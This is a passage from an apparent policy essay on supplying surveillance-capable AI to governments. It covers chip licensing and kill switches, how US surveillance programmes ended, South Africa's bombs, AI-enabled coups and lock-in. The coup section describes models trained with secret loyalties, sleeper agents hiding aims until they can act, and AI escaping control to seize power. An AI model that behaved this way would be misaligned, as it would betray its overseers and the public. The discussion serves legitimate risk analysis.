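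Engineers have proposed ways to make withdrawal work even after delivery. The best-developed idea is offline licensing, in which an AI chip runs only while it has a valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. The chip counts the computation it performs, and once it has used up the allowance, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key. Someone can carry the key to the chip by hand, so the scheme could work on an air-gapped network, where a supplier otherwise has no technical way to withdraw what it has delivered.

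In 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* described a version that a chipmaker could install by updating a chip's firmware, the basic software built into it. The paper estimated that existing chips could support this within a year if they had three common security features: accepting only genuine firmware, blocking a return to older versions, and keeping a secure record when the power is off. In 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still treated the scheme as something future chips might include, probably only if a law or treaty required it. Nvidia, the main chipmaker, opposed the idea, saying in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

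The designs are meant to enforce export controls and to let regulators halt the training of dangerous models, not to help a supplier prevent misuse by a government customer. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, so a computing allowance can restrict it without much affecting other work. Searching a population's messages with a finished model takes far less, so an allowance large enough for an agency's legitimate work would probably also cover a good deal of misuse.

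A government could also stretch its allowance. If a licence covers a month of full use, an agency that runs its chips at a tenth of capacity can make it last ten months. The government could also ask for several licences in advance, reasonably arguing that it might lose contact with the supplier in a war. An expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would then need a clock its owner could not change.

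Another approach locks the model instead of the chip. The supplier delivers encrypted weights, and a server releases the key only to hardware that proves it is genuine and running approved software. The weights should then be unusable anywhere else. Nvidia already sells AI chips with the necessary protections, and cloud companies offer them to keep customers' data private, so this is closer to practical use than offline licensing. To withdraw the model, the supplier would withhold the key the next time the system started. This works only if the supplier controls the key server, and on a secret network the government would want to run that server itself.

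Both methods are vulnerable to an owner with physical access and plenty of time. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* offers some reassurance that such attacks would probably be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. This is less reassuring for a national government than for smugglers, because a government has laboratories, may need only a few hundred chips for a surveillance task, and can order a domestic chipmaker to help. In October 2025, academic researchers also showed that fairly cheap equipment attached to a server could defeat the kind of protections that locked weights rely on. Chipmakers can improve their designs, but this does not fix chips they have already delivered.

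A working switch would create its own dangers. Anyone who stole the signing keys could disable all of a country's chips at once, or issue unlimited licences. The intruder in the Greek wiretapping case also exploited a function that the supplier had built in. A faulty renewal system could do the same damage without an attacker. An agency that uses the chips for air defence or hospital records has good reason to refuse that risk, even if its intentions are honest.

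The objection about power is harder to address through design. Berger asks where a company that cuts off a surveillance programme should stop, and whether it would also have to worry about a government's use of Word, Excel or Windows. Handing the licences to a public regulator would take the decision away from the company, but the regulator would probably answer to the same government that the supplier wanted to be able to cut off.

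## How governments have ended their own surveillance powers

A supplier that cannot take back a system depends on the government to give it up. Governments are better placed to end a system's use because they own the computers, employ the staff and write the laws. They have occasionally done so, but usually only in part.

### What theory predicts

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that election winners design public agencies with their own later defeat in mind. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, quotes Moe's later remark that a winning group "does not own what it creates", since the next winners can redirect the agency or wreck it. Winners therefore write rigid mandates, hire professionals who guard their independence, limit political oversight and expand the role of the courts. They accept these protections even though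 they make the agency clumsier. The protections work best in a system like the American one, where opponents can block a repeal at several points.

A government could apply this logic to a surveillance programme in two opposite ways, neither of which involves closing it. A government that feared its successor would abolish the programme might shield it from oversight, which would also make misuse easier. One that feared misuse would instead write a narrow mandate and involve the courts.

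De Figueiredo turned Moe's argument into a repeated game and got a different result. Party A wins each election with probability γ, and party B wins otherwise. The winner runs its own programme and decides whether to overturn its rival's. A party gets 1 in a period when only its own programme runs, 0 when only its rival's does, and β when both run. Each party values a period at δ times the one before. Suppose the parties keep a truce in which each leaves the other's programme in place, but once either breaks it, both overturn each other's programmes whenever they win. Keeping the truce is worth β/(1−δ) to A. Breaking it is worth 1 now and 1 in every later period that A wins, for a total of 1 + δγ/(1−δ). A therefore keeps the truce only if β is at least 1 − δ(1−γ).

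If δ is 0.9, β has to be at least 0.55 when the parties are evenly matched and at least 0.91 when A wins nine elections in ten. Close competition makes restraint easier because a party that nearly always wins has little to fear from a rival that is seldom in office. De Figueiredo then lets the parties give something up to protect their programmes. When one side nearly always wins, only the weaker side does this.

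For AI surveillance, this suggests that a dominant party will leave its tools flexible because it expects to keep them, while a party that rarely governs will write strict limits into law when it is in office. But the worst a rival can do in the game is abolish a programme, whereas the builders of a surveillance system may have more to fear from a rival that keeps it.

Besley and Persson (2009), in *The Origins of State Capacity*, come closer to that danger. In their model, one of two groups governs and decides how much to invest in the state's power to tax and to enforce contracts. The next government may use the taxing power for something everybody needs, such as defence in a war, or to take money from the other group. Slightly simplified, the value to the governing group of more taxing power is

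V = p·a + (1 − p)(s − w)·d

Here p is the chance of a common need, a is the value of meeting it, s is the group's chance of holding power next time, w is the group's share of the economy's productive wealth, and d measures how strongly governments favour their own side.

Let p be 0.2, a be 3, w be 0.5 and d be 2. A group with a 70% chance of staying in power values the capacity at 0.92, so it invests. A group with a 10% chance values it at −0.04 and does not invest. If a greater threat of war raises p to 0.3, the second group values the capacity at 0.34 and also invests.

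If we apply the model to spying on opponents instead of taxing them, it predicts that governments build less surveillance capacity when they expect to lose power and more when they feel threatened from outside. The second prediction fits the United States after the attacks of September 2001, but the first fits badly with the Obama administration, which widened the intelligence agencies' powers days before Donald Trump took over. The model also assumes that capacity never shrinks, so a government that fears its successor can only stop adding to what already exists.

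### Why outgoing governments seldom dismantle

Governments can dismantle their surveillance systems before they leave office, but they have strong reasons not to. If an attack follows, voters will blame the government that switched the system off, but they will blame its successor for any misuse. Outgoing leaders also hope to return to office, and many do not believe they will lose until the votes are counted. They then have only a few weeks left, during which they still need the system.

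Dismantling a surveillance system may also achieve little, since a successor with a majority can rebuild it. Courts can also stop a government from deleting the records it collected. In March 2014 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused to let the government keep phone records for more than five years. A federal judge in California then ordered the NSA to preserve them because they were evidence in lawsuits against the programme.

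Only one of the four cases below involves a government destroying a capability shortly before a feared rival took power, and historians disagree about whether it did so because of the rival.

### Phone records

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001, at first on the president's authority alone and from 2006 under secret court orders. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Edward Snowden's leak exposed the programme in June 2013. The following January, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference.

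The statute behind the programme, section 215 of the Patriot Act, was due to expire on 1 June 2015. In May a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the section had never authorised bulk collection. Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies. With a court's approval, the NSA could request the records of a suspect number and of numbers up to two steps away from it. The NSA's legal power was much narrower, but 40 targets still produced 534 million records in 2017, including duplicates.

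In 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it deleted everything it had collected under the new system. By early 2019 it had stopped using the system. The oversight board later put the system's cost at about $100 million over four years. In that time the system twice produced information that the FBI could not get elsewhere, and one of those leads resulted in an investigation.

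The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress in August 2019 to make the power permanent, in case it became useful again. Agencies rarely volunteer to lose a power, partly because they give up nothing by keeping one they don't use. The power expired on 15 March 2020 because the House and Senate passed different renewals and then failed to agree. Trump, who was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. Investigators could still use the power in cases that had begun before the deadline.

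The NSA could do without the programme because it had other sources. It had closed a similar programme for email records in 2011, and *The New York Times* reported in 2015 that the agency had found other ways to get much the same data, including collection abroad.

### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a project called Total Information Awareness to find terrorists by searching for suspicious patterns in records such as travel bookings, purchases and medical files. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, ran it. A jury had convicted him in 1990 of lying to Congress in the Iran–Contra affair, though an appeals court overturned the verdict.

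*The New York Times* described DARPA's Total Information Awareness project in November 2002, and within three months Congress had barred its use on Americans without specific permission. DARPA renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. In July 2003 senators discovered that the office running it, headed by John Poindexter, also planned a market in which traders could bet on events such as assassinations. Poindexter resigned in August, and that autumn Congress removed the project's funding and closed the office.

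The law contained an exception, with details in a classified annex, for tools that agencies would use against foreigners. In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the project's main components had moved to a research group at NSA headquarters under new names. The prototype that tied the project together was now called "Basketball". Research on protecting the privacy of people in the databases had reportedly ended. When Senator Ron Wyden asked at a hearing that month whether parts of the project had moved, Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, offered to answer in closed session.

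Harris relied on documents and unnamed sources, and the government has never published a full account. If the reporting is right, Congress abolished an office and a name, but much of the research continued with less public scrutiny. The project was still experimental, so Congress was not taking away a tool that thousands of staff depended on.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' messages from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI can search the collected data for Americans' messages without a warrant.

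EPIC's *FISA Section 702* notes that Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years in 2024, so it was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one Trump had demanded. Both failed, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, and Congress extended the section to 30 April. On 29 April the House approved a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill added penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written reasons for searches about Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and Congress passed a second short extension, to 12 June.

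Negotiators were making progress on a compromise to renew Section 702 until Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence in early June. Pulte, a housing regulator, was known for using his housing post to attack the president's perceived enemies. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the section while Pulte was Trump's choice. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill. The Senate rejected an extension on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, and the House failed to pass one on 11 June, the day before Section 702 expired.

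Collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the 2008 law, existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year order in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, by the Brennan Center's calculation. A company that stops cooperating risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Proton quotes Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, as saying that the data already collected "would remain available to search".

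Once the March order expires, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court has recently granted a few hundred such orders a year, so it could not issue them for most of the current targets. Two senior Republican senators have suggested drafting an executive order to fill the gap.

The sunset clause mattered mainly because it meant that deadlock favoured the programme's critics instead of its supporters. To repeal a permanent law, critics would have needed majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. Because this law had an expiry date, they only had to block its renewal. The difficulty of passing legislation, which Moe expected to protect established programmes, therefore made this one harder to continue.

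The deadline also gave critics bargaining power. In return for the April extension, Wyden secured a promise that the government would declassify a secret court opinion on the programme within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The government had still not published the court's March order by early December. Existing orders outlast the law, so Congress could miss its June deadline with little immediate effect. This sensibly protects against a sudden loss of intelligence, but it made the expiry date much weaker than it looked.

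In November the Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress. Supporters of Section 702 now want to renew it before the new members arrive, by attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that next year "it's going to be a very different 702". This is close to what Moe predicted, because people who expect to lose control of a policy are trying to settle it first. But Himes belongs to the winning party, so the split is between the programme's supporters and its critics, and both parties include some of each. Congress had still not renewed the section in early December.

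### South Africa's bombs

South Africa's white-minority government built six nuclear bombs and began a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990, and engineers finished the work in 1991. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that July. De Klerk revealed the bombs' existence in March 1993, and the African National Congress won the first election open to all races in April 1994.

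De Klerk attributed the decision to the end of the threat that had justified the bombs. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Soviet Union was withdrawing from the region. The bombs had also become an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the country's atomic energy corporation, gave much the same account.

Many outside observers suspected that the government also wanted to keep the bombs from the ANC, which had friendly relations with Libya and Cuba. The timing is consistent with this, since de Klerk legalised the ANC on 2 February 1990 and signed the dismantling order on 26 February. Officials also shredded the programme's records, though a government would also do that to stop bomb designs from spreading to anyone. But de Klerk had started the review in 1989, when his party still hoped to share power and keep a veto rather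 than hand over to a majority government.

In a 2001 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Peter Liberman weighed the reduced threat against other explanations, including the change of leader and the wish to rejoin the world economy. These motives are compatible, and fear of the ANC may have added to them. No published document shows that this fear was decisive, so the case is only suggestive evidence that governments disarm to keep power from a successor.

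The ANC did inherit the programme's highly enriched uranium, which was the hardest part of the bombs to make. South Africa kept roughly 220 kilograms of it under international inspection, and later ANC governments refused American requests to give it up.

### Which conditions recur

| Condition | Phone records | Total Information Awareness | Section 702 | South African bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
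| Public exposure first | Yes, 2013 | Yes, 2002 | Yes, 2013 | No, only suspicion |
| Fixed expiry date | Yes | Only the yearly budget | Yes | No |
| Low usefulness | Yes, measured | Untested | No, by the government's account | Yes, in leaders' judgement |
| High running cost | Only for the results | No | Unpublished | No, but high diplomatic cost |
| Easy substitute | Yes | Yes, another agency | Only for some targets | No |
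| Distrust of those in charge | Yes, in 2020 | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Result | Programme ended | Office closed, research reportedly continued | Law lapsed, collection continues | Bombs destroyed, uranium kept |

Snowden exposed both the NSA's phone records programme and its surveillance under Section 702, and both had expiry dates. Congress narrowed the phone records programme in 2015 but renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024. Exposure and an expiry date were therefore not enough to end a programme that its users valued. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure does not show how much the agencies could have learned in other ways, but the government could make no similar claim for the phone records.

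Cost seems to have mattered least. The United States was spending around $80 billion a year on intelligence at the time, so $25 million a year for phone records looked wasteful only because the results were so poor. South Africa's bombs were also cheap. By de Klerk's account, the whole programme cost less than 800 million rand. The main harm was to the country's foreign relations.

A government can close a programme more easily when it has a substitute, but closing it then removes less capability. The NSA could do without the phone records because it had other sources, and the Total Information Awareness office could close because another agency took over the research. South Africa had nothing to replace its bombs, so destroying them removed the capability, although they could be rebuilt from the uranium. Section 702 has no full substitute, which gives Congress a strong reason to renew it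 but also means that truly ending it would make a difference.

In all three American cases, legislators distrusted a particular person or agency: Poindexter in 2003, the FBI in 2020 and Pulte in 2026. Legislators who had accepted the general risk of a bad successor for years reacted when they could name the official. In two of the cases the powers had an expiry date, so legislators could end them by not renewing them. Without an expiry date, Pulte's critics would have had to pass a repeal over the president's veto.

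Four cases cannot show how often any of this works, especially as agencies may have quietly closed programmes that nobody outside knows about.

### How AI changes the conditions

The clearest difference between the phone records program and Section 702 is that the phone records were much less useful, and AI could narrow that gap by making stored data more useful. Analysts could do little with most of the half-billion call records, but a model could link them to other records. An evaluation that found a database nearly worthless in 2014 may be a poor guide to its worth today.

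But the gain depends on the purpose. Suppose 300 people in a country of 300 million are planning attacks, and a model identifies all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 300,000 innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Even better models may therefore be poor at finding unknown terrorists. A government that wants to follow 300 known journalists doesn't have this problem, because it already has their names. Official reviews judge surveillance systems by their success against terrorism, so they could rate a system as useless even if it would serve a bad successor well. In the United States such reviews are also harder to get, since the board that assessed the phone records program lost its quorum in January 2025.

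Expiry dates on collection powers also restrict less when surveillance depends more on analysis than on collection. The lapse of Section 702 set an end date for collecting new messages under it, but did not delete messages already collected or restrict the software that searches them. An agency could use a better AI model to search the same archive after the collection power ended. To prevent this, a sunset clause would also have to cover the stored records and searches of them.

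Running costs will probably fall as models get cheaper, which removes one of the few reasons an agency has to close a disappointing programme on its own. Substitutes are also easier to find. In 2003 DARPA was funding research into linking and searching scattered records. An agency today can buy products that do much of this, so Congress could close one office and find that three others had bought similar software.

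It would also be harder to confirm that a government has given up surveillance capabilities than nuclear weapons. After South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors compared its uranium with years of production records to check that none was missing. Unlike uranium, which is scarce and cannot be duplicated, a model or a database can be copied in minutes, so inspectors who watched an agency delete one copy would not know how many were left.

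## Whether AI could make misuse permanent

People who call a surveillance capability irreversible can mean that it is hard to remove, that a bad government holding it is harder to vote out, or that no later generation could undo what that government did. The long lives of databases, platforms and contracts are evidence only of the first. Voters have changed the president three times while ICE has kept the same case system. Voters in Brazil, Poland and Hungary also removed governments whose agencies had spied on opponents, though the spying may have won those governments some votes.

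The earlier arithmetic depends heavily on how long a bad government lasts. In the two-period example it did 250 units of harm, which could be 50 a year for five years. If it instead does 50 a year until somebody removes it, and the yearly chance of removal is v, then on average it lasts 1/v years and does H = 50/v units of harm. Irreversible supply is worth 20 − p(10 + H), where p is the chance of a bad government, so it is better than refusing only if p is below 20/(10 + H).

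| Yearly chance of removal, v | Average years in power | Harm, H | Supply beats refusal if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 250 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 500 | 3.9% |
| 2% | 50 | 2,500 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.04% |

In the bottom row, the decision depends on whether the chance of a bad government is above or below 1 in 2,500, and counting past governments cannot show which. A supplier therefore needs to judge whether AI lowers v and whether it could bring v close to zero.

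### Orders that need people

The people who can refuse a ruler's orders include soldiers, police, election officials and intelligence analysts. Donald Trump pressed officials in Georgia to find votes after the 2020 election, but they did not. In Brazil, the heads of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to support Jair Bolsonaro's attempt to stay in power.

Refusals can matter even if they are rare. Suppose an illegal order needs 300 people to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of blocking or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If software does most of the work and the order needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%.

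Human officials influence each other. Soldiers who see their comrades obey usually obey too, and one open refusal can start many. Copies of an AI model are more alike than any group of soldiers, so nearly all of them will obey or refuse a given order, depending on how the model was trained. A government that replaces its staff with one model therefore exchanges many small checks for a single large one, controlled by whoever trains the model.

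Judging by Palantir's figures, planning air strikes already takes fewer people. Commanders, pilots and technicians still have to act on the plans, so the number of people who could stop an attack has fallen much less than the number who plan it.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, published the fullest account of where this could lead, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). The paper argues that such AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy, and it describes three ways this might happen.

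A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to the leader's own office. In one of the paper's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems into every part of the executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and AI replaces them. In another, an army hurries to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first.

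Someone inside an AI company might also train a model to appear law-abiding while secretly serving a particular person or group, and then have that model help build its successors. Forethought considers company leaders the greatest source of this risk. Researchers have already built demonstration models, called "sleeper agents", that hide an aim until they can act on it.

Finally, a small group could keep the best models to itself. It might use them to design weapons, hack into other people's military systems, or find weaknesses in a constitution.

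The proposed safeguards for developers include:

- rules, both in the model's training and in government contracts, against helping with a coup;
- tests of those rules by several independent groups;
- audits for secret loyalties, covering the training data and code as well as the model;
- security strong enough to stop the company's own executives from using an unrestricted model;
- access to the most capable models for several independent parties.

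Governments would require these measures by law or through their purchasing. They would also forbid partisan uses of government AI and build technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive. They would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that no one can unilaterally remove others, such as government oversight and terms of service that the supplier enforces technically. That is less reassuring given that the Pentagon's copy of Claude had no such technical enforcement and the surveillance oversight board lost its quorum.

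Using several suppliers protects against a hidden loyalty in one company's model, because the other models would probably not share it. But it also lets officials send a refused request to a different model, so the safeguard works best if every supplier has trained its models to refuse the same things.

The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that this was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years. A supplier whose current model falls short still cannot dismiss the argument, because the agency can later connect a better model to the same platform. An agency with a 4% chance each year of giving up a function, the rate suggested by the surveillance platforms, has about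 a two-thirds chance of still having that function in ten years.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

No AI-enabled coup has happened yet, so the available evidence concerns the milder question of whether AI helps existing rulers keep control. Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They used news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and also found 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

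Unrest led police in prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary), the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter.

Police buy facial recognition where there is unrest, so a simple comparison of places could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility help predict whether it will also break out in a given prefecture. They tested whether weather that usually comes with unrest had a smaller effect on unrest where the police already had more AI.

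The study found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and that a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half. The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% range from almost nothing to about half.

Two checks make the result more believable. When other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, bought AI, it had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. Cameras without the AI did not reduce unrest either.

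Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the only measured evidence that AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs. Hiring fewer officers is still far from replacing them all, and those who work at desks can also refuse orders.

The study measures small local events, averaging between two and three per prefecture per quarter, and cannot show whether AI helps a government survive a national uprising or an election. The police also chose where to put the AI, so some unmeasured difference between places could explain part of the effect. The data end before language models could read people's messages. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

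### Exports to other governments

Chinese companies also sell this technology abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) listed 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, using company websites, news reports and other public sources. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries, averaging 18 deals each compared with 8.5, partly because they are richer. To allow for this, the study compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics. By this measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy (95% range roughly 2 to 42 points), while American exports showed no such bias.

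Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. They did not buy more of China's other advanced technologies in those years, and mature democracies showed no similar pattern. The purchases coincided with declines in the quality of elections, measured by factors such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. But a government cracking down may buy surveillance AI and harass the opposition for the same reason, so this does not show that the AI made elections worse. Companies may also have kept some deals quiet, and the study had prices for only about 5% of the deals in its data.

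Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, came closer to measuring what buyers do with such technology. They examined 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, and used countries without Huawei projects to estimate what would have happened in each country without them. They found that the projects increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and punishment for online posts in autocracies, but found none of these effects in democracies.

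Carter and Carter attribute the difference to courts, legislatures, independent media and civil society, and to what governments want the technology for. This is reassuring for a supplier to a democracy while those institutions hold, but it is less informative about a successor that weakens them before using the equipment. There may also have been too few democracies where this happened to affect the average.

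### The limits of predictive repression

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that people overestimate what AI can do for a repressive ruler. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With a low threshold, the police harass many innocent people and cause resentment, but with a high one they miss real opponents. The paper calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

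As in the search for unknown terrorists, the difficulty is greatest when the targets are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an active dissident, and a system flags 99% of dissidents but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a population of one million, it would flag 99 of the 100 dissidents and 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Only about 1% of the 10,098 people flagged would be dissidents.

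A better model may produce fewer false alarms, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged per million | Dissidents flagged per million | Dissidents' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

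A government could also check people twice. If a second model with the same error rates read the messages of everyone flagged, it would clear all but about 100 of the innocent people, and around half of the people still flagged would be dissidents. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such checks to overwhelm human analysts, but a language model can do them at little expense. The calculation optimistically assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, when sarcasm that fooled the first may well fool the second.

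Improvements in AI do less to weaken their other arguments. People change their behaviour when they know what the police are looking for, so a model trained on last year's dissidents may miss this year's. Local officials also falsify the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when they want vigilance. More computing power does not solve either problem, so false alarms may never fall to the levels in the bottom rows of the table.

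But a ruler may not care about false alarms. In a country of 50 million, the original system would flag about 505,000 people, including 4,950 of the 5,000 dissidents. A government willing to detain or threaten everyone flagged would catch nearly every dissident without knowing who the dissidents were.

The main obstacle to indiscriminate repression is backlash. China's strict Covid controls used a phone app that could confine people to their homes, often without explanation. In November 2022, protests broke out across the country, and in December the government abruptly loosened the controls. But it stayed in power, and the police detained some protesters.

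Iran shows more clearly what happens when a government accepts the backlash. It had installed AI cameras to enforce the dress code for women, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras did not stop women from defying the code, or millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. The protests are good evidence that AI could not prevent an uprising. The crackdown is also a reason to take the coup argument seriously, because the government needed armed men willing to shoot, and autonomous weapons might one day replace them.

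Officials who already have a list of names do not need prediction. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for identifying known people, who would include the leaders of most opposition parties.

AI might also weaken governments. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI could make a state more despotic, but also that a state could lose authority because private groups gain similar powers. The evidence suggests that AI can help an autocracy suppress local unrest. Whether it makes an elected government harder to remove is still mostly theoretical, because no government has yet replaced the people who could refuse its orders with AI.

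### Lock-in across generations

The claim that misuse could last forever depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any mental work a skilled person can. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years.

They reached this conclusion by considering why institutions usually change or collapse. Founders die, and their heirs want different things. But an institution could store its goals in an AI system, copy the system exactly and use error correction to repair any damage. It could keep copies in many places in case of fire or war. If the systems drifted from their original goals as they learned, the institution could restart an early copy to check them. It would also need enough power to defeat any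 rebels or foreign armies.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares the restarted copy to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on what the US Constitution means. The article adds that death has always limited how long one group's values last, and that digital minds would not have to die.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the danger to arise while AI is compressing a century of technological progress into less than a decade. A dictator with an automated army and civil service would no longer need supporters who could desert. The regime could keep its AI workforce loyal by saving a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing the workforce with fresh copies of it. They also think such rapid growth would make a world government more likely, either because one country outgrew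 all the others combined or because the major powers agreed to it. That government would face no competing states, so its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

Some people who take lock-in seriously have doubted the case for it. A post on the blog Cold Takes, *Weak point in "most important century"*, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's argument about AI and called the blog's treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but it argues that lock-in is possible and does not show that it is likely.

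For lock-in to happen, several things would have to be true at once, and government systems in 2026 are far from most of them.

| What lock-in requires | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI obeys the regime reliably | Models have refused some requests from the Pentagon and the US public health agency |
| Its loyalty never changes | Agencies replace model versions every year or two, and the Pentagon changed its main supplier in about seven months |
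| AI and robots do all the essential work | AI searches, identifies, ranks and plans, but people make the arrests and maintain the machines |
| No outside rival can defeat the regime | The United States and China both have advanced AI, and the best open-weight models trail the leaders by months |

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) look more closely at the third requirement in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They compared six systems in use in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including number-plate readers, facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They expected the features that help authoritarian practices to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in different combinations. One such feature was that users did not follow the rules meant to keep humans in control. An official who approves whatever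 the system recommends is not much of a check, so some of the protection that staff provide can disappear long before AI replaces them. With only six cases, the study cannot show how common this is.

Reliable obedience is the hardest requirement to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that researchers have no agreed way to align and control advanced AI. A dictator who cannot trust an AI army may hesitate to build one. But AI systems that escaped human control might seize power themselves, so unreliable obedience does not necessarily make anyone else safer.

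Rivals are a weaker protection than they seem. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 despite having much stronger enemies, because an enemy has to be willing to fight as well as able to win. But to last for a very long time, a regime would have to survive every rival, internal split and technical failure. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it could face no more than a 0.07% risk of falling each year. With a 1% risk each year, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. That is far from permanent, but most adults alive when such a regime began would die before it ended.

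## What the argument implies for suppliers

A supplier that accepts the argument still has to decide whether to sell to the government, and on what terms. It can refuse, supply a system only for some uses, supply a system that it can later withdraw, or supply a system for any lawful use.

If a supplier refuses to sell AI to a good government, that government goes without the supplier's system, but a bad successor can't inherit it. This protection doesn't depend on a contract, an off switch or a court. But if a competitor sells to the government instead, the successor inherits the competitor's system on the competitor's terms, and the supplier that refused can't influence those terms or see how officials use the system.

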